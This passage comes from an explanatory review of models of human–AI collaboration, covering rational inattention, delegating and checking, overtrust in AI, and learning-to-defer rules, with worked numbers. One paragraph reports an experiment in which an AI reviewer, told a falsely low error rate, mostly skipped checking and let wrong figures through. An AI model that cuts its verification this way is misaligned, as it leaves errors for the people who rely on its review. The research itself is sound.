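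Gans's measure of reading effort is rough. It depends only on what the output reveals about the state, so reading forty pages that reveal nothing counts as no effort. The work of operating a tool, such as setting Kirlik's autopilot, has to be added to the model separately.

### Fixed tests and more than two states

The guarantee that accuracy never falls depends on people being able to learn in any way they like. Boyacı and colleagues show this with a counterexample in which the person has only one kind of test, which is right 70% of the time and costs 0.1. If the prior probability that the state is good is 0.5, the person takes one test and is right 70% of the time. Now add a machine that gives a positive reading five times in six, which raises that probability to 0.6, and otherwise proves that the state is bad. At 0.6, a test would add 0.1 to accuracy and cost 0.1, so the person may as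 well answer without it. Overall accuracy is then 5/6 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 1 = 66.7%, down from 70% without the machine.

One reason Boyacı and colleagues give for preferring rational inattention is that a model in which free and perfectly accurate information makes people less accurate is not credible. That judgement is open to doubt. Clinicians often have to choose from a fixed list of tests, and one who becomes fairly confident after seeing a machine's reading might skip a test that would have caught a mistake.

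The same thing can happen in rational inattention models with more than two states. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) prove that advice never lowers the quality of decisions when there are two states, whatever the payoffs, and then give an example with three. A patient has a 30% chance of being low-risk, a 10% chance of being a severe case, and a 60% chance of having a condition that makes treatment harmful. Treatment is worth 1, 3 and −3 in these cases, respectively. Withholding treatment is worth 0, and λ is 1.

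A clinician working alone runs some tests and treats 86% of the severe cases, 44% of the low-risk patients and 1% of those whom treatment harms, for an average benefit of 0.364. Suppose an AI identifies every severe case without error. The clinician treats all of these patients, but finding the low-risk patients among the rest is no longer worth the effort, so the clinician stops testing and treats no one else. The average benefit falls to 0.300.

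The clinician is better off without the tests, which took effort worth 0.244, but the patients are worse off. An employer who sees only the results would conclude that the AI had done harm, although it made no mistakes and the clinician responded sensibly. If the AI's output had been too hard to read, the clinician would have kept testing. Chen and colleagues therefore find that making advice easier to interpret can lower the quality of decisions.

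Boyacı and colleagues have a three-state version in which accuracy never falls. But every correct answer in that version is worth the same, and Chen and colleagues prove that accuracy never falls in such problems with an entropy cost. Accuracy can fall when the stakes differ between states, as they usually do in medicine.

### Does entropy describe real effort?

Economists have used rational inattention to study people at work, including tennis umpires, but laboratory experiments can test its assumptions more directly. In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2023) showed people a screen of red and blue balls and asked them to make choices whose payoffs depended on how many were red. People generally made some mistakes, even though there was no time limit and anyone who found counting effortless could have been right every time.

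When the reward for being right changed, 81% of participants behaved consistently with the broad theory that people weigh accuracy against some cost of attention. That cost varied widely between people. Adding an option could make people choose an existing option more often. This makes sense if the new option gives them a reason to look more carefully, but models with fixed attention rule it out.

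Entropy did less well as the measure of cost. Dean and Neligh found that people typically respond less to incentives than an entropy cost implies, and *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy* (Caplin and Dean, 2013) had earlier found the same. In Boyacı and colleagues' model, doubling the stakes when λ is 1 raises the accuracy of someone who thinks from 73% to 88%, and real people would probably improve by less. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) attributes the mismatch to the way an entropy cost fixes how sensitive attention is to incentives, and proposes a more flexible cost.

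Participants also found it easier to tell 60 red balls from 50 than 51 from 50. An entropy cost ignores such differences in difficulty. *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019) credits the entropy model with several successful predictions, including some about international trade, but discusses the same weakness. This could matter a good deal here, because if a machine settles the easy cases and leaves the person with those that are hardest to tell apart, each unit of entropy will take more effort to remove than before, and the model will underestimate the person's work.

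The model implies that final accuracy doesn't depend on the prior. When Dean and Neligh varied the prior, some of their data fitted the corresponding prediction and some did not.

These findings cast more doubt on the numbers than on the main theorem. Chen and colleagues' proof for two states holds for any cost equal to the expected fall in some concave measure of uncertainty, not just entropy. It therefore covers some of the alternatives that best fit Dean and Neligh's data, but not those that make cost a nonlinear function of the fall in entropy.

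### Trusting a machine that makes mistakes

The assumption that the machine makes no errors is the hardest to defend for current AI. The theorem still holds for a machine that makes errors if the person knows how common they are or trusts the machine too little, but it can fail if the person trusts the machine too much.

Suppose the prior is 0.5, λ is 0.5, and the chance that only the machine's fact is positive is 0.15. The person is right 88.1% of the time alone and 92.3% of the time with an error-free machine. If the machine wrongly gives a negative reading in 20% of good cases, and the person still treats every negative reading as proof, accuracy falls to 82.5%, which is worse than having no machine. The break-even error rate is about 8.5%. Someone who believes the machine is never wrong has no reason to look for its mistakes, so nothing in the model would lead them to discover the problem.

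## Models of delegating and then checking

Much of today's AI produces finished work, such as a report or a program, unlike the machine in Boyacı and colleagues' model. A person who delegates to it has to decide how hard to look for mistakes. The basic rule assumes that checking adds a fixed amount to accuracy and to cost. Huang and colleagues let the worker choose how much to check and ask whether that choice also suits the employer.

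### The worker's two choices

The worker chooses d, the probability of delegating a task to the AI, and s, the effort put into verification after delegating. Both run from 0 to 1. Working by hand, the worker succeeds with probability p_w (the p_h of the basic rule), while the AI succeeds with probability p_a. If the AI has made an error, the worker finds it with probability φ(s) and then does the task again from scratch. The chance of success is therefore

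(1 − d)·p_w + d·p_a + d(1 − p_a)·φ(s)·p_w.

The three terms cover tasks done by hand, tasks the AI gets right, and AI errors that the worker finds and puts right. With no effort the worker finds nothing, and each extra unit of effort finds fewer errors than the last. The cost is

(1 − d)·C_w + d[C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a)·φ(s)·C_w],

where C_w is the cost of doing the task by hand, C_a the cost of running the AI and C_v(s) the cost of verification. C_w appears twice because a worker who finds an error has to do the task after all.

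As before, let V be the value to the worker of success rather than failure. Since d is a probability, the worker's utility is a weighted average of two amounts, one for working by hand and one for delegating. It therefore rises or falls in a straight line as d increases. Compared with working by hand, the worker gains d·f(s), where

f(s) = V(p_a − p_w) + C_w − C_a + (1 − p_a)(V·p_w − C_w)·φ(s) − C_v(s).

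The first three terms are the basic rule for delegating without a check, and the last two are the net value of checking. The worker should delegate every time if f(s) is positive at the best level of checking, and never delegate if it is negative. Delegating half the time is never better than both of these options.

### The worker gains and the employer loses

The employer's utility has the same form as the worker's, with different numbers. In Huang and colleagues' main example, the worker values success 14 units more than failure (a benefit of 8 plus an avoided loss of 6), and the employer values it 26 units more (14 plus 12). The employer gives the worker's effort 30% of the weight that the worker does. The worker is right 75% of the time, and the AI, which costs nothing to run, is right 65% of the time.

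Workers differ in two abilities. Execution efficiency, β, sets the cost of working by hand, which is 5(1 − β). Verification ability, α, sets how many errors the worker finds with effort s, given by φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs). Verification costs s.

Suppose a worker has β = 0.5 and loses 2.5 in utility by doing a task by hand. Delegating without checking raises the worker's utility by 1.1 (14 × (−0.10) + 2.5 = +1.1). It lowers the employer's utility by 1.85 (26 × (−0.10) + 0.3 × 2.5 = −1.85).

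This worker checks only if α is above 0.179, because the first bit of checking raises the worker's utility by (1 − 0.65)(14 × 0.75 − 2.5) × 2α = 5.6α per unit of effort, while the effort itself lowers it by 1. A worker with α = 0.1 therefore delegates and never checks. For a worker with α = 1, the best effort solves 5.6/(1 + 2s)² = 1, which gives s = 0.68, enough to find 58% of the AI's errors.

| | No AI | AI, α = 0.1 | AI, α = 1 |
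|---|---|---|---|
| What the worker does | Works by hand | Delegates, never checks | Delegates and checks |
| Chance of success | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Cost to the worker | 2.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Worker's utility | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Employer's utility | 6.75 | 4.9 | 8.5 |

The worker with α = 0.1 is rational and unbiased but delegates more than is best for the employer. If the worker and employer had the same objective, access to AI could never make the employer worse off, because the worker could always ignore it.

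Requiring everyone to check would not fix the problem. Even at full effort (s = 1), the worker with α = 0.1 finds only 17% of the AI's errors, and the employer's utility reaches 5.7, well below the 6.75 it would be without the AI. Workers with α between 0.18 and 0.37 check voluntarily, but find too few errors to bring the employer's utility above 6.75. Banning the AI would restore utility to 6.75 for all these workers, but would reduce it by 1.7 on every task done by the worker with α = 1.

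In the model, AI also changes which workers an employer should want. Without AI, only β matters. A slow worker with β = 0.2 is then worth 6.3 to the employer, less than the worker in the table. With AI, the same slow worker is worth 8.1 if they are a good checker, with α = 1.

### Abrupt switches

A faster worker, with β = 0.8, has less to gain from delegating, because a task done by hand costs only 1. Delegating without a check would lower this worker's utility by 0.4, so delegating is worthwhile only if the worker can check well. The worker does everything by hand at α = 0.35, but at α = 0.36 delegates everything and puts in 0.76 units of checking per task.

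The employer's utility meanwhile falls from 7.20 to 7.05, because the worker has become just good enough at checking to make delegating worthwhile for the worker but not for the employer.

A more accurate AI can do the same. Suppose a worker with β = 0.8 and α = 0.1 was working by hand, and the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 70%. Delegating without checking now raises the worker's utility by 14 × (−0.05) + 1 = 0.3, so the worker delegates everything. The employer's utility drops from 7.2 to 6.2.

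Huang and colleagues suggest that switches like these may explain why oversight sometimes fails suddenly. This seems more plausible for one worker than for a whole organisation, whose workers differ in ability and would switch at different times. The switch between unchecked and checked delegation is also more gradual than the one between working by hand and delegating. In the main example, a worker whose α passes 0.179 checks very little at first, then more as α rises. Checking starts at a substantial amount only under other assumptions, for instance if the first few minutes of it are especially demanding.

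### What the employer can do

One remedy is to give the worker a larger stake in success, but this works mainly on people who are already close to changing their behaviour. Suppose the employer gives the worker 1 unit of its own benefit from each success. A worker with β = 0.71 and α = 0.1, who was only just willing to delegate, goes back to working by hand, and the employer's utility rises from 4.9 to 6.3. The worker in the table with α = 0.1 still delegates without checking, and the employer's utility falls from 4.9 to 4.25 because it gives up more for the same behaviour.

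Another is to pay for checking itself, which is possible only if the employer can observe it. A payment of 0.2 per unit of effort lowers the α at which the worker in the example starts to check from 0.179 to 0.143. (The pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant also rises as errors become rarer, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.)

Training can raise either ability. Huang and colleagues find that raising α is usually the cheaper way to bring a worker up to standard, but they assume that a unit of α costs as much as a unit of β, even though the two scales have no common measure. For the worker in the table with α = 0.1, meeting the employer's standard of 6.4 takes an improvement of about 0.22 in either ability. Better checking meets the standard because the worker catches more of the AI's errors, while greater speed meets it because the worker stops delegating.

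### Limited attention, mistaken beliefs and partial delegation

In one of Huang and colleagues' variations on the model, the worker has limited time or attention, so (1 − d)·C_w + d·C_v(s) cannot exceed, say, 0.6. The worker with β = 0.8 and α = 0.1 would rather do everything by hand, but each task takes 1 unit, so the worker must delegate at least 40% of them to the AI. This worker doesn't want to check the delegated tasks either, because checking would catch too few errors to justify the effort. The employer's utility falls from 7.2 to about 6.3, and neither a bonus nor an appeal to be careful would give the worker more time.

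In another version, the worker misjudges the AI's accuracy. If the same worker believes the AI is right 70% of the time when the true figure is 65%, the worker expects to gain 0.3 by delegating without checking but actually loses 0.4, and the employer's utility falls from 7.2 to 4.9. Underestimating the AI can protect the employer. A worker with β = 0.7 and α = 0.1 who knows the true figure delegates everything unchecked, which leaves the employer with 4.9. If that worker instead believes the AI is right 60% of the time, the worker does the work by hand and the employer gets 7.05. But underestimating the AI also stops some good checkers from using it when it would have helped.

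The third version adds a cost of 0.1·d² for fitting the AI into one's work, which can make it sensible to delegate only some tasks. A worker for whom f is 0.1 then delegates half of them, and a worker for whom f is 0.2 or more still delegates all. Delegation now rises gradually with f until it reaches 0.2, instead of jumping from none to all, but the conflict between worker and employer remains.

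All of these versions assume that a worker who finds an error and redoes the task succeeds with probability p_w, the same as for any other task. The favourable cases depend a good deal on this assumption, but an AI is more likely to fail on hard tasks, and people do worse on those too. Suppose the worker with α = 1 and β = 0.5 succeeds only half the time on tasks the AI got wrong. Checking is then less useful, so the worker does less of it, and overall success falls from 80% to 73%. The worker still prefers to delegate, but the employer's utility is 6.66, slightly lower than without AI. Huang and colleagues do have a version in which tasks differ in difficulty, but the worker makes a separate choice for each level, as if the difficulty were known in advance.

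The model also assumes that checking never does harm. Real reviewers sometimes overrule a correct answer.

### One clinician's data

To show how an employer might apply the model, Huang and colleagues fit it to the clinician described earlier, who got one more X-ray case fully right with the AI's output than the AI did alone. They infer from that one case that the clinician found 9% of the AI's errors, and use this figure to calculate a verification ability of 0.108.

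The figure of 116.8 seconds a case with the AI is an adjusted time. The clinician's recorded time was longer with the AI's output than without it, which Huang and colleagues attribute to reading the output and entering information, and they subtract an allowance for this. The saving of 55.7 seconds in the earlier calculation depends entirely on that allowance. On the recorded times, the clinician was slower with the AI as well as less accurate, so working alone would be better however much a correct reading is worth. Huang and colleagues also leave out the cases in which the clinician seemed to overrule a correct AI reading, 4.9% of the total, because the model does not allow for them.

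The exercise also does not test the model's main claim, because nobody observed a choice to delegate. The experimenters decided which cases the clinician would read with the AI's output. Huang and colleagues estimate that a correct reading was worth 4,646 seconds, or 77 minutes, to the clinician, assuming that the amount of checking was already optimal. They assume the employer's stakes rather than estimating them. The clinician had the X-ray and the AI's probabilities side by side, which is closer to taking advice than to delegating and then checking. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration of how to derive parameters from data.

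### Spreading effort over many projects

The models so far leave out that a worker who saves time on one task can start another. Qi and Wang (2026) model this choice in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*. Their worker has a fixed amount of time, C, and takes on as many projects as fit within it. Each project takes time t₀ to set up. The AI then attempts it, and the worker spends time t reviewing and correcting the result.

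Let a be the AI's ability, so that the AI succeeds on its own with probability 1 − e^(−a). If it fails, the worker puts the project right with probability 1 − e^(−t). A project then fails only if both fail, which has probability e^(−a) × e^(−t), and the worker completes C/(t + t₀) projects. The expected number of successes is

R = (1 − e^(−a−t)) · C/(t + t₀).

More time per project raises the first factor and lowers the second. Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives the best review time, which satisfies

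e^(a+t) = t + t₀ + 1.

As a rises, the best amount of review, t, falls, and it reaches zero when a is ln(1 + t₀). A worker who judges the AI correctly always gets more done with a better AI. While any review is worthwhile, R at the optimum is C/(t + t₀ + 1), which rises as t falls. Once t reaches zero, R keeps rising with a.

A worker who misjudges the AI solves the same equation, but uses the ability they believe the AI has instead of its true ability. Qi and Wang define ability as the AI's scale multiplied by a factor for how well scale translates into success at the task. They assume that people know the scale, for example from the model's version or price, but misjudge the factor. The believed ability is therefore a constant multiple of the true ability, and the gap between them widens as the AI improves.

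Suppose t₀ is 1, C is 100, and one worker believes the AI to be three times as able as it is while another believes it to be a third as able. The expected successes are:

| True ability a | AI's success rate alone | Judged correctly | Overestimated threefold | Underestimated threefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 0.10 | 10% | 33.4 | 32.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.20 | 18% | 35.1 | 26.7 | 34.8 |
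| 0.23 | 21% | 35.7 | 20.6 | 35.3 |
| 0.50 | 39% | 42.4 | 39.3 | 39.7 |
| 0.69 | 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 43.1 |

At a = 0.20, the worker who judges the AI correctly takes on 54 projects and succeeds at 65% of them. The worker who overestimates it takes on 85 and succeeds at 32%, a worse result than with no AI. At a = 0.23, this worker stops reviewing, and output is at its lowest. Beyond that point, the worker has no review effort left to cut, so improvements in the AI raise output again. With these numbers, if a worker overestimates the AI by a factor of more than about 1.8, some level of AI is worse than none.

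### Why the direction of the mistake matters

When the AI improves, output changes for two reasons:

dR/da = ∂R/∂a + (∂R/∂t)·(dt/da).

The first term is the direct benefit of a better AI, which is always positive. The second is the effect of the worker changing the time t spent on each project. Since t falls or stays the same as the AI improves, dt/da is negative or zero. A worker who overestimates the AI already spends too little time on each project, so spending more would raise output and ∂R/∂t is positive. If t falls further, the second term is negative and can outweigh the first. A worker who underestimates the AI spends too much time on each project, so spending less would raise output and ∂R/∂t is negative. The second term is then positive or zero, so a better AI cannot reduce output.

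Underestimating the AI can also be the worse mistake. In the last row of the table, a worker who underestimates it keeps checking its work and loses 6.9 successes. A worker who overestimates it loses none, because the AI is now good enough that even a worker who judges it correctly would not review its work. Overestimating does the most harm when the AI is useful but still needs help.

The model also depends on the mistake lasting. At a = 0.23, the overconfident worker expects half of the projects to succeed, but about a fifth do. Most people would notice this if they saw the results soon. Qi and Wang argue that the mistake can last because tasks vary, new AI systems arrive before people have learned the limits of the old ones, and people often find out whether the AI was right only when they follow it. Their argument is more convincing for a legal memo or a medical decision than for a program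 that fails its tests the same day.

An employer who pays for the AI has a further reason to worry. Let k be the cost of using it on one project and r the employer's return from a success. The employer would like a review time that satisfies

e^(−a−t)(t + t₀ + 1) = 1 − k/r,

which is longer than the worker would choose, because every extra project adds a cost that the worker ignores. With a = 0.20 and k equal to a tenth of r, the employer wants a review time of 1.01 and the worker chooses 0.85. Overestimation widens this gap. A worker who put the AI's ability at 0.095, about half its true value, would choose exactly what the employer wants. Training that corrected this worker's belief would raise the worker's output and lower the employer's profit.

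Qi and Wang find that correcting workers' beliefs about the AI reliably benefits the employer only when workers overestimate it. Charging workers for part of the AI's cost also makes them take on fewer projects and review each one longer. In their numerical examples, the employer can pass on the whole cost when the AI is cheap. When it is expensive, a large charge makes workers stop using it, starting with those who underestimate it.

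### The price of misplaced trust

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) expresses in minutes the loss from misjudging an AI's error rate. In its model, a reviewer takes κ minutes on average to find an error, if there is one, and R minutes to repair it. A missed error causes c minutes of later work. If a share q of drafts contain an error, the best checking time is κ·ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R) is the error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile.

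With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, q† is 0.85%. The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes checking a draft if the AI is wrong in 10% of drafts, and less than a minute if it is wrong in 1%. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts still contain an error after checking. Improving the AI therefore saves the reviewer time, but it doesn't make the final work more accurate until the AI's error rate falls below 0.85% and the reviewer stops checking.

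If the reviewer believes the error rate is 1% when it is 10%, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes on each draft but lets errors through in 8.5% of them. If m is the factor by which the reviewer overrates the AI's reliability, the net loss is κ(m − 1 − ln m), here 33.5 minutes a draft. Underrating it by the same factor wastes only 7 minutes. These amounts depend on the assumption that steady searching finds errors at a constant rate. Lijo also proves that, whatever the pattern of searching, overrating the AI never lengthens the work or reduces the errors that get through.

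Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer instead of people. It checked short financial briefs containing nine figures, and Lijo instructed it to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. When 30% of the drafts contained an error and the reviewer knew it, no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Telling it to treat the stated track record as unverified made little difference.

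The reviewer adjusted its effort less smoothly than the formula implies. When it was told the true error rate, over a range of rates, it checked either every figure or none in 96% of its reviews, and it switched between the two at around the rate where they cost the same. The instructions stated both costs, so this is evidence about how an AI reviewer uses the costs it is given, not about how people weigh their own effort.

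## Rules for dividing cases between an algorithm and a person

In most of the models so far, tasks are similar, so a person who delegates one delegates them all. Real cases differ, and a deferral rule can divide them between the algorithm and a person based on the algorithm's confidence in each. The earliest such rules did not depend on who would handle the cases the algorithm passed on.

### The reject option

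In 1970, C. K. Chow studied classifiers (algorithms that assign each case to a category) that can decline to answer. Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, a correct answer as no loss, and declining as a fixed loss of c. If the classifier is right about a case with probability p_a, answering loses 1 − p_a on average, so it should decline when 1 − p_a is greater than c. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) describe this rule as predicting only when one is at least 1 − c confident. If c is 0.10, the classifier needs at least 90% confidence to answer. If c is 0.30, it needs at least 70%.

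The fixed cost has to cover everything that happens after the classifier declines a case, including mistakes by whoever takes it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, object that these mistakes are more likely in some cases than in others. They imagine a program that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but does badly on a form without pigment. Chow's rule would pass patients with this form to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising it, they would be better off with the program's uncertain answer.

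### Learning to defer

Madras and colleagues instead propose learning to defer, which trains the algorithm to minimise the whole system's losses, including those from the person's mistakes on deferred cases. They prove that the reject option is the special case of learning to defer in which the person's loss is the same on every case.

This leads to the basic rule for deferring, applied to one case at a time. If p_h(x) and p_a(x) are the probabilities that the person and the algorithm are right about case x, the algorithm should defer when

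p_h(x) − p_a(x) > c.

Here c is the cost of asking the person, (c_h − c_a)/V, on a scale where a mistake costs 1.

Suppose the person is right 85% of the time, and asking them is worth the effort only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. When the algorithm is 70% confident, deferring raises that chance by 15 points, so it should defer. When it is 80% confident, deferring adds only 5 points, so it should decide the case itself. At 75%, the two choices are equally good.

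If the person is equally accurate on all cases, Chow's rule gives the same answer, provided c is set to 0.25, the sum of the person's error rate (0.15) and the penalty for asking (0.10). The rules differ when the person's accuracy varies. If it is 95% for most cases and 60% for a rarer kind, the algorithm should defer the common cases when its confidence is below 85% and the rare ones only when it is below 50%. With Chow's single threshold of 75%, it would defer a rare case at 70% confidence, which incurs the 0.10 penalty and lowers the chance of a correct answer from 70% to 60%.

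The same reasoning applies to bias. If a doctor is biased against a group of patients, Madras and colleagues would have a less biased algorithm defer fewer of that group's cases to the doctor.

### Why training needs a substitute for the real loss

To apply the rule, a system has to learn both probabilities from past cases, using the correct answers and the person's answers. Ideally, training would directly minimise the system's mistakes. But a small adjustment to the algorithm usually changes no answers, and only occasionally flips a case between right and wrong. The number of mistakes therefore has a slope of zero almost everywhere, and standard training methods need a slope to follow downhill.

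Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity that stands in for the real one. A surrogate is consistent if driving it down to its minimum also produces the best possible decisions by the real loss. Mozannar and Sontag found the first consistent surrogate for learning to defer. They treat "defer" as one more label beside the possible answers. The system gives every label a share, q, and the shares add up to 1. For a case whose correct answer is y, the surrogate loss is

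−ln q_y − [1 if the person was right, 0 if not] × ln q_defer.

Training thus raises the share of the correct answer every time, and the share of "defer" whenever the person was right. Over many similar cases, the best shares are proportional to the probability of each answer and to the person's accuracy. Suppose two possible answers have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, and the person is right 85% of the time. Dividing each number by their sum, 1.85, gives shares of 38% and 16% for the two answers and 46% for "defer". "Defer" has the largest share, and deferring is the right decision if asking the person is free. A more general version of the surrogate allows for the cost of asking.

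Reasonable-looking surrogates can fail this test. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a system chooses between two experts and decides whether to buy extra information for the one it chooses. The first expert's total cost is 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it. The second expert's is 0.20 either way. The system should choose the first expert and buy nothing. But a surrogate that multiplies a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for buying the information can rank each expert by twice the square root of the product of the two costs. That gives 0.60 for the first expert and 0.40 for the second, so the system picks the second because of the 0.90 cost of an option it would never have used.

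Consistency is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because it assumes that training can choose from all possible functions and reaches the minimum. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) distinguish it from a guarantee that applies to the limited family of functions actually in use. Under that guarantee, if some function in the family would make the system error-free, minimising the surrogate finds one. Mozannar and Sontag's original surrogate lacks this property, but Mao and colleagues construct surrogates that have it for systems with several experts.

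The other guarantee limits how bad the decisions can be when training stops short of the minimum. Montreuil and colleagues prove such a bound for a standard surrogate. If costs run from 0 to 1 and training gets within 0.01 of the surrogate's minimum, the expected cost of the decisions is within 0.20 of the best possible, which is a wide margin compared with an asking cost of 0.10.

Training the classifier first, then giving each case to whichever of the classifier and the person has the higher estimated confidence, is simple but can fail. Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which a person classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, while the classifier can only separate cases with a straight line. If the classifier is trained alone, its line has to suit both groups and will probably fit neither. Training it together with the deferral rule can leave the larger group to the person, so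 that the line only has to fit the smaller one.

### Labels, changing experts and advice

Training a deferral rule usually requires every expert's answer to every training case, which undermines the aim of saving experts' effort. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that consults at most one expert per case. The method picks an expert at random, and is more likely to consult them when the deferral rules still under consideration disagree more about that expert. To avoid distorting the results, it gives more weight to answers that it was less likely to request. In the paper's experiments, it matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the expert queries. The experts can be large AI models as well as people, so the method may save computing rather than labour.

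Experts also come and go, and their accuracy changes. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that learns as it handles cases and finds out only whether the answer it used was right. The paper gives an upper limit on the system's regret, which is its total loss beyond that of the best rule chosen in hindsight. This limit grows in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the number of cases, so the limit on regret per case shrinks slowly. Halving it takes eight times as many cases, or four times as many under more favourable conditions.

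A person's accuracy can change within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy patients correctly cleared fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The paper's system adjusts by tracking whether the person's recent answers were right. It outperformed standard learning to defer on three tasks, though with simulated experts. The system can observe the person's accuracy only on cases it defers, and only if someone later verifies the answers. If it stops deferring after a run of mistakes, it can't observe whether the person has recovered.

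Montreuil and colleagues let the system choose both which expert to consult and what information that expert sees. It makes both choices before seeing the information, by minimising the expected loss plus the fees for the expert and the information. Suppose one expert is wrong 15% of the time, with or without a patient's full history, and another is wrong 20% of the time without the history and 6% with it. If both experts charge the same and the fee for the history is 0.05, the second expert with the history is the better choice (0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11, against 0.15 for the first), even though they are worse than the first without it.

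All these systems still hand over the whole decision. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example where this wastes information. The person and the algorithm are each right half the time, and so is any rule for choosing between them, but an algorithm that combines its own information with one fact from the person does better. This can happen, for instance, when the answer depends on whether two facts match and the person and the algorithm each have only one of them.

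### Spending the effort that deferral saves

As Huang and colleagues observed, most of these methods treat human accuracy as fixed, which is their main weakness. Madras and colleagues explicitly model the person as a fixed black box. But an algorithm that takes over some cases leaves people more time for the others, which should make them more accurate.

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, include this by giving the planner a budget, B, of human effort. Let g(x) be the algorithm's expected error on case x, and f(x, k) the error when people put k units of effort into it. The planner chooses a set S of cases to automate and an amount of effort k_x for each remaining case, so as to minimise

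Σ g(x) over the cases in S + Σ f(x, k_x) over the rest, with Σ k_x ≤ B.

The simplest policy spreads human effort evenly over the cases the algorithm doesn't handle. If the algorithm handles a fraction α of all cases, each remaining case gets 1/(1 − α) times as much effort as before. Raghu and colleagues give every case a triage score equal to the human error at this higher level of effort minus the algorithm's error, and automate the cases with the highest scores.

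Suppose there are enough doctors to read every image once. If an algorithm takes two thirds of the images, three doctors can read each remaining image. If each doctor is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. In practice, doctors tend to make mistakes on the same images, so the gain would be smaller.

Raghu and colleagues tested dividing cases between doctors and an algorithm, using photographs of the back of the eye that doctors check for retinal damage caused by diabetes. The error rate was about 5.5% for the doctors and about 4% for the algorithm working alone. Dividing the images and reallocating the doctors' effort reduced it to about 3.5%, even though the doctors were more reliable than the algorithm on only about 5% of the images.

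The algorithm's uncertainty alone could pick out 35% of the images on which it made no mistakes, and predicting both the algorithm's and the doctors' errors raised this to 44%. Someone who considers an algorithm's mistake much worse than a doctor's could therefore still automate a large share of such work, if new images resemble those in the test.

However, Raghu and colleagues reallocated the doctors' grades after the images had been graded. No doctor worked through a pile of only difficult images. The result assumes that doctors would read such a pile as accurately as they read the same images mixed with easy ones.

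### When deferring makes the person less accurate

Deferred cases lengthen a person's queue unless someone reduces their other work. Suppose the longer queue lowers the person's accuracy in the earlier example from 85% to 78%. With an asking cost of 0.10, the algorithm should now defer only when its confidence is below 68%. It should keep the case at 70% confidence that it previously deferred, because deferring would raise the chance of a correct answer by 0.08, which is less than the asking cost.

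Changing the threshold is not enough if the deferrals themselves cause the drop. Take a batch of 100 cases in which the algorithm is 60% confident about 20, 70% confident about another 20, and over 80% confident about the rest. The person is right 85% of the time when handling 20 cases but only 78% of the time when handling 40. Compared with automating everything, the net gains, counted in correct answers, are:

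| Cases deferred | Person's accuracy | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 at 60% confidence | 85% | 3.0 |
| All 40, assuming accuracy stays the same | 85% | 4.0 |
| All 40, with the drop in accuracy | 78% | 1.2 |

A rule that assumes the person's accuracy is fixed defers all 40 cases, for a predicted gain of 4.0 but an actual gain of 1.2. Deferring the second 20 reduces the gain by 1.8. Only 0.4 of that loss comes from those cases, and the other 1.4 comes from extra mistakes on the first 20, which a case-by-case comparison leaves out. Deferring the second 20 is worthwhile only if the person's accuracy stays above 82.5%.

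Re-estimating accuracy every day would not solve the problem either. After a day with 40 deferrals, the system would measure 78% accuracy and defer only 20 cases. The next day it would measure 85% and defer 40 again.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* by planning for a whole session. They use a Markov decision process, as Kirlik did for his autopilot, in which the state includes the number of cases the person has already handled. The person's accuracy rises as they warm up, then falls. In one of their settings, it starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%. The system maximises total accuracy while keeping the share of deferred cases within set limits. It was more accurate than earlier methods at the same share of deferrals, but Zhang and colleagues simulated the people, and their simulation leaves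 out the recovery a real person could get from a break.

Fatigue makes people less accurate, but people also choose how much effort to make. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. *Who Should Do What?*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, models this kind of response. A coordinator assigns each task to the AI, to the person, or to the AI with human review, and the person adjusts their effort to the AI's accuracy. The solution is a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which the coordinator and the person each do the best they can given what the other does, and the options open to each may depend on the other's choices.

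A deferral rule trained on answers that people gave while working alone may therefore overestimate how well they will review an AI they consider reliable. It could also underestimate how well they will do on cases that the algorithm defers without showing a prediction, since people who know they receive only difficult cases have good reason to examine them more carefully.

### When the person decides what to hand over

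So far in this section, a system has sorted the cases. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies the opposite arrangement, in which a person decides which cases to delegate to a machine and nobody checks what the machine does with them. The aim is to design the machine so that the person and the machine do as well as possible together.

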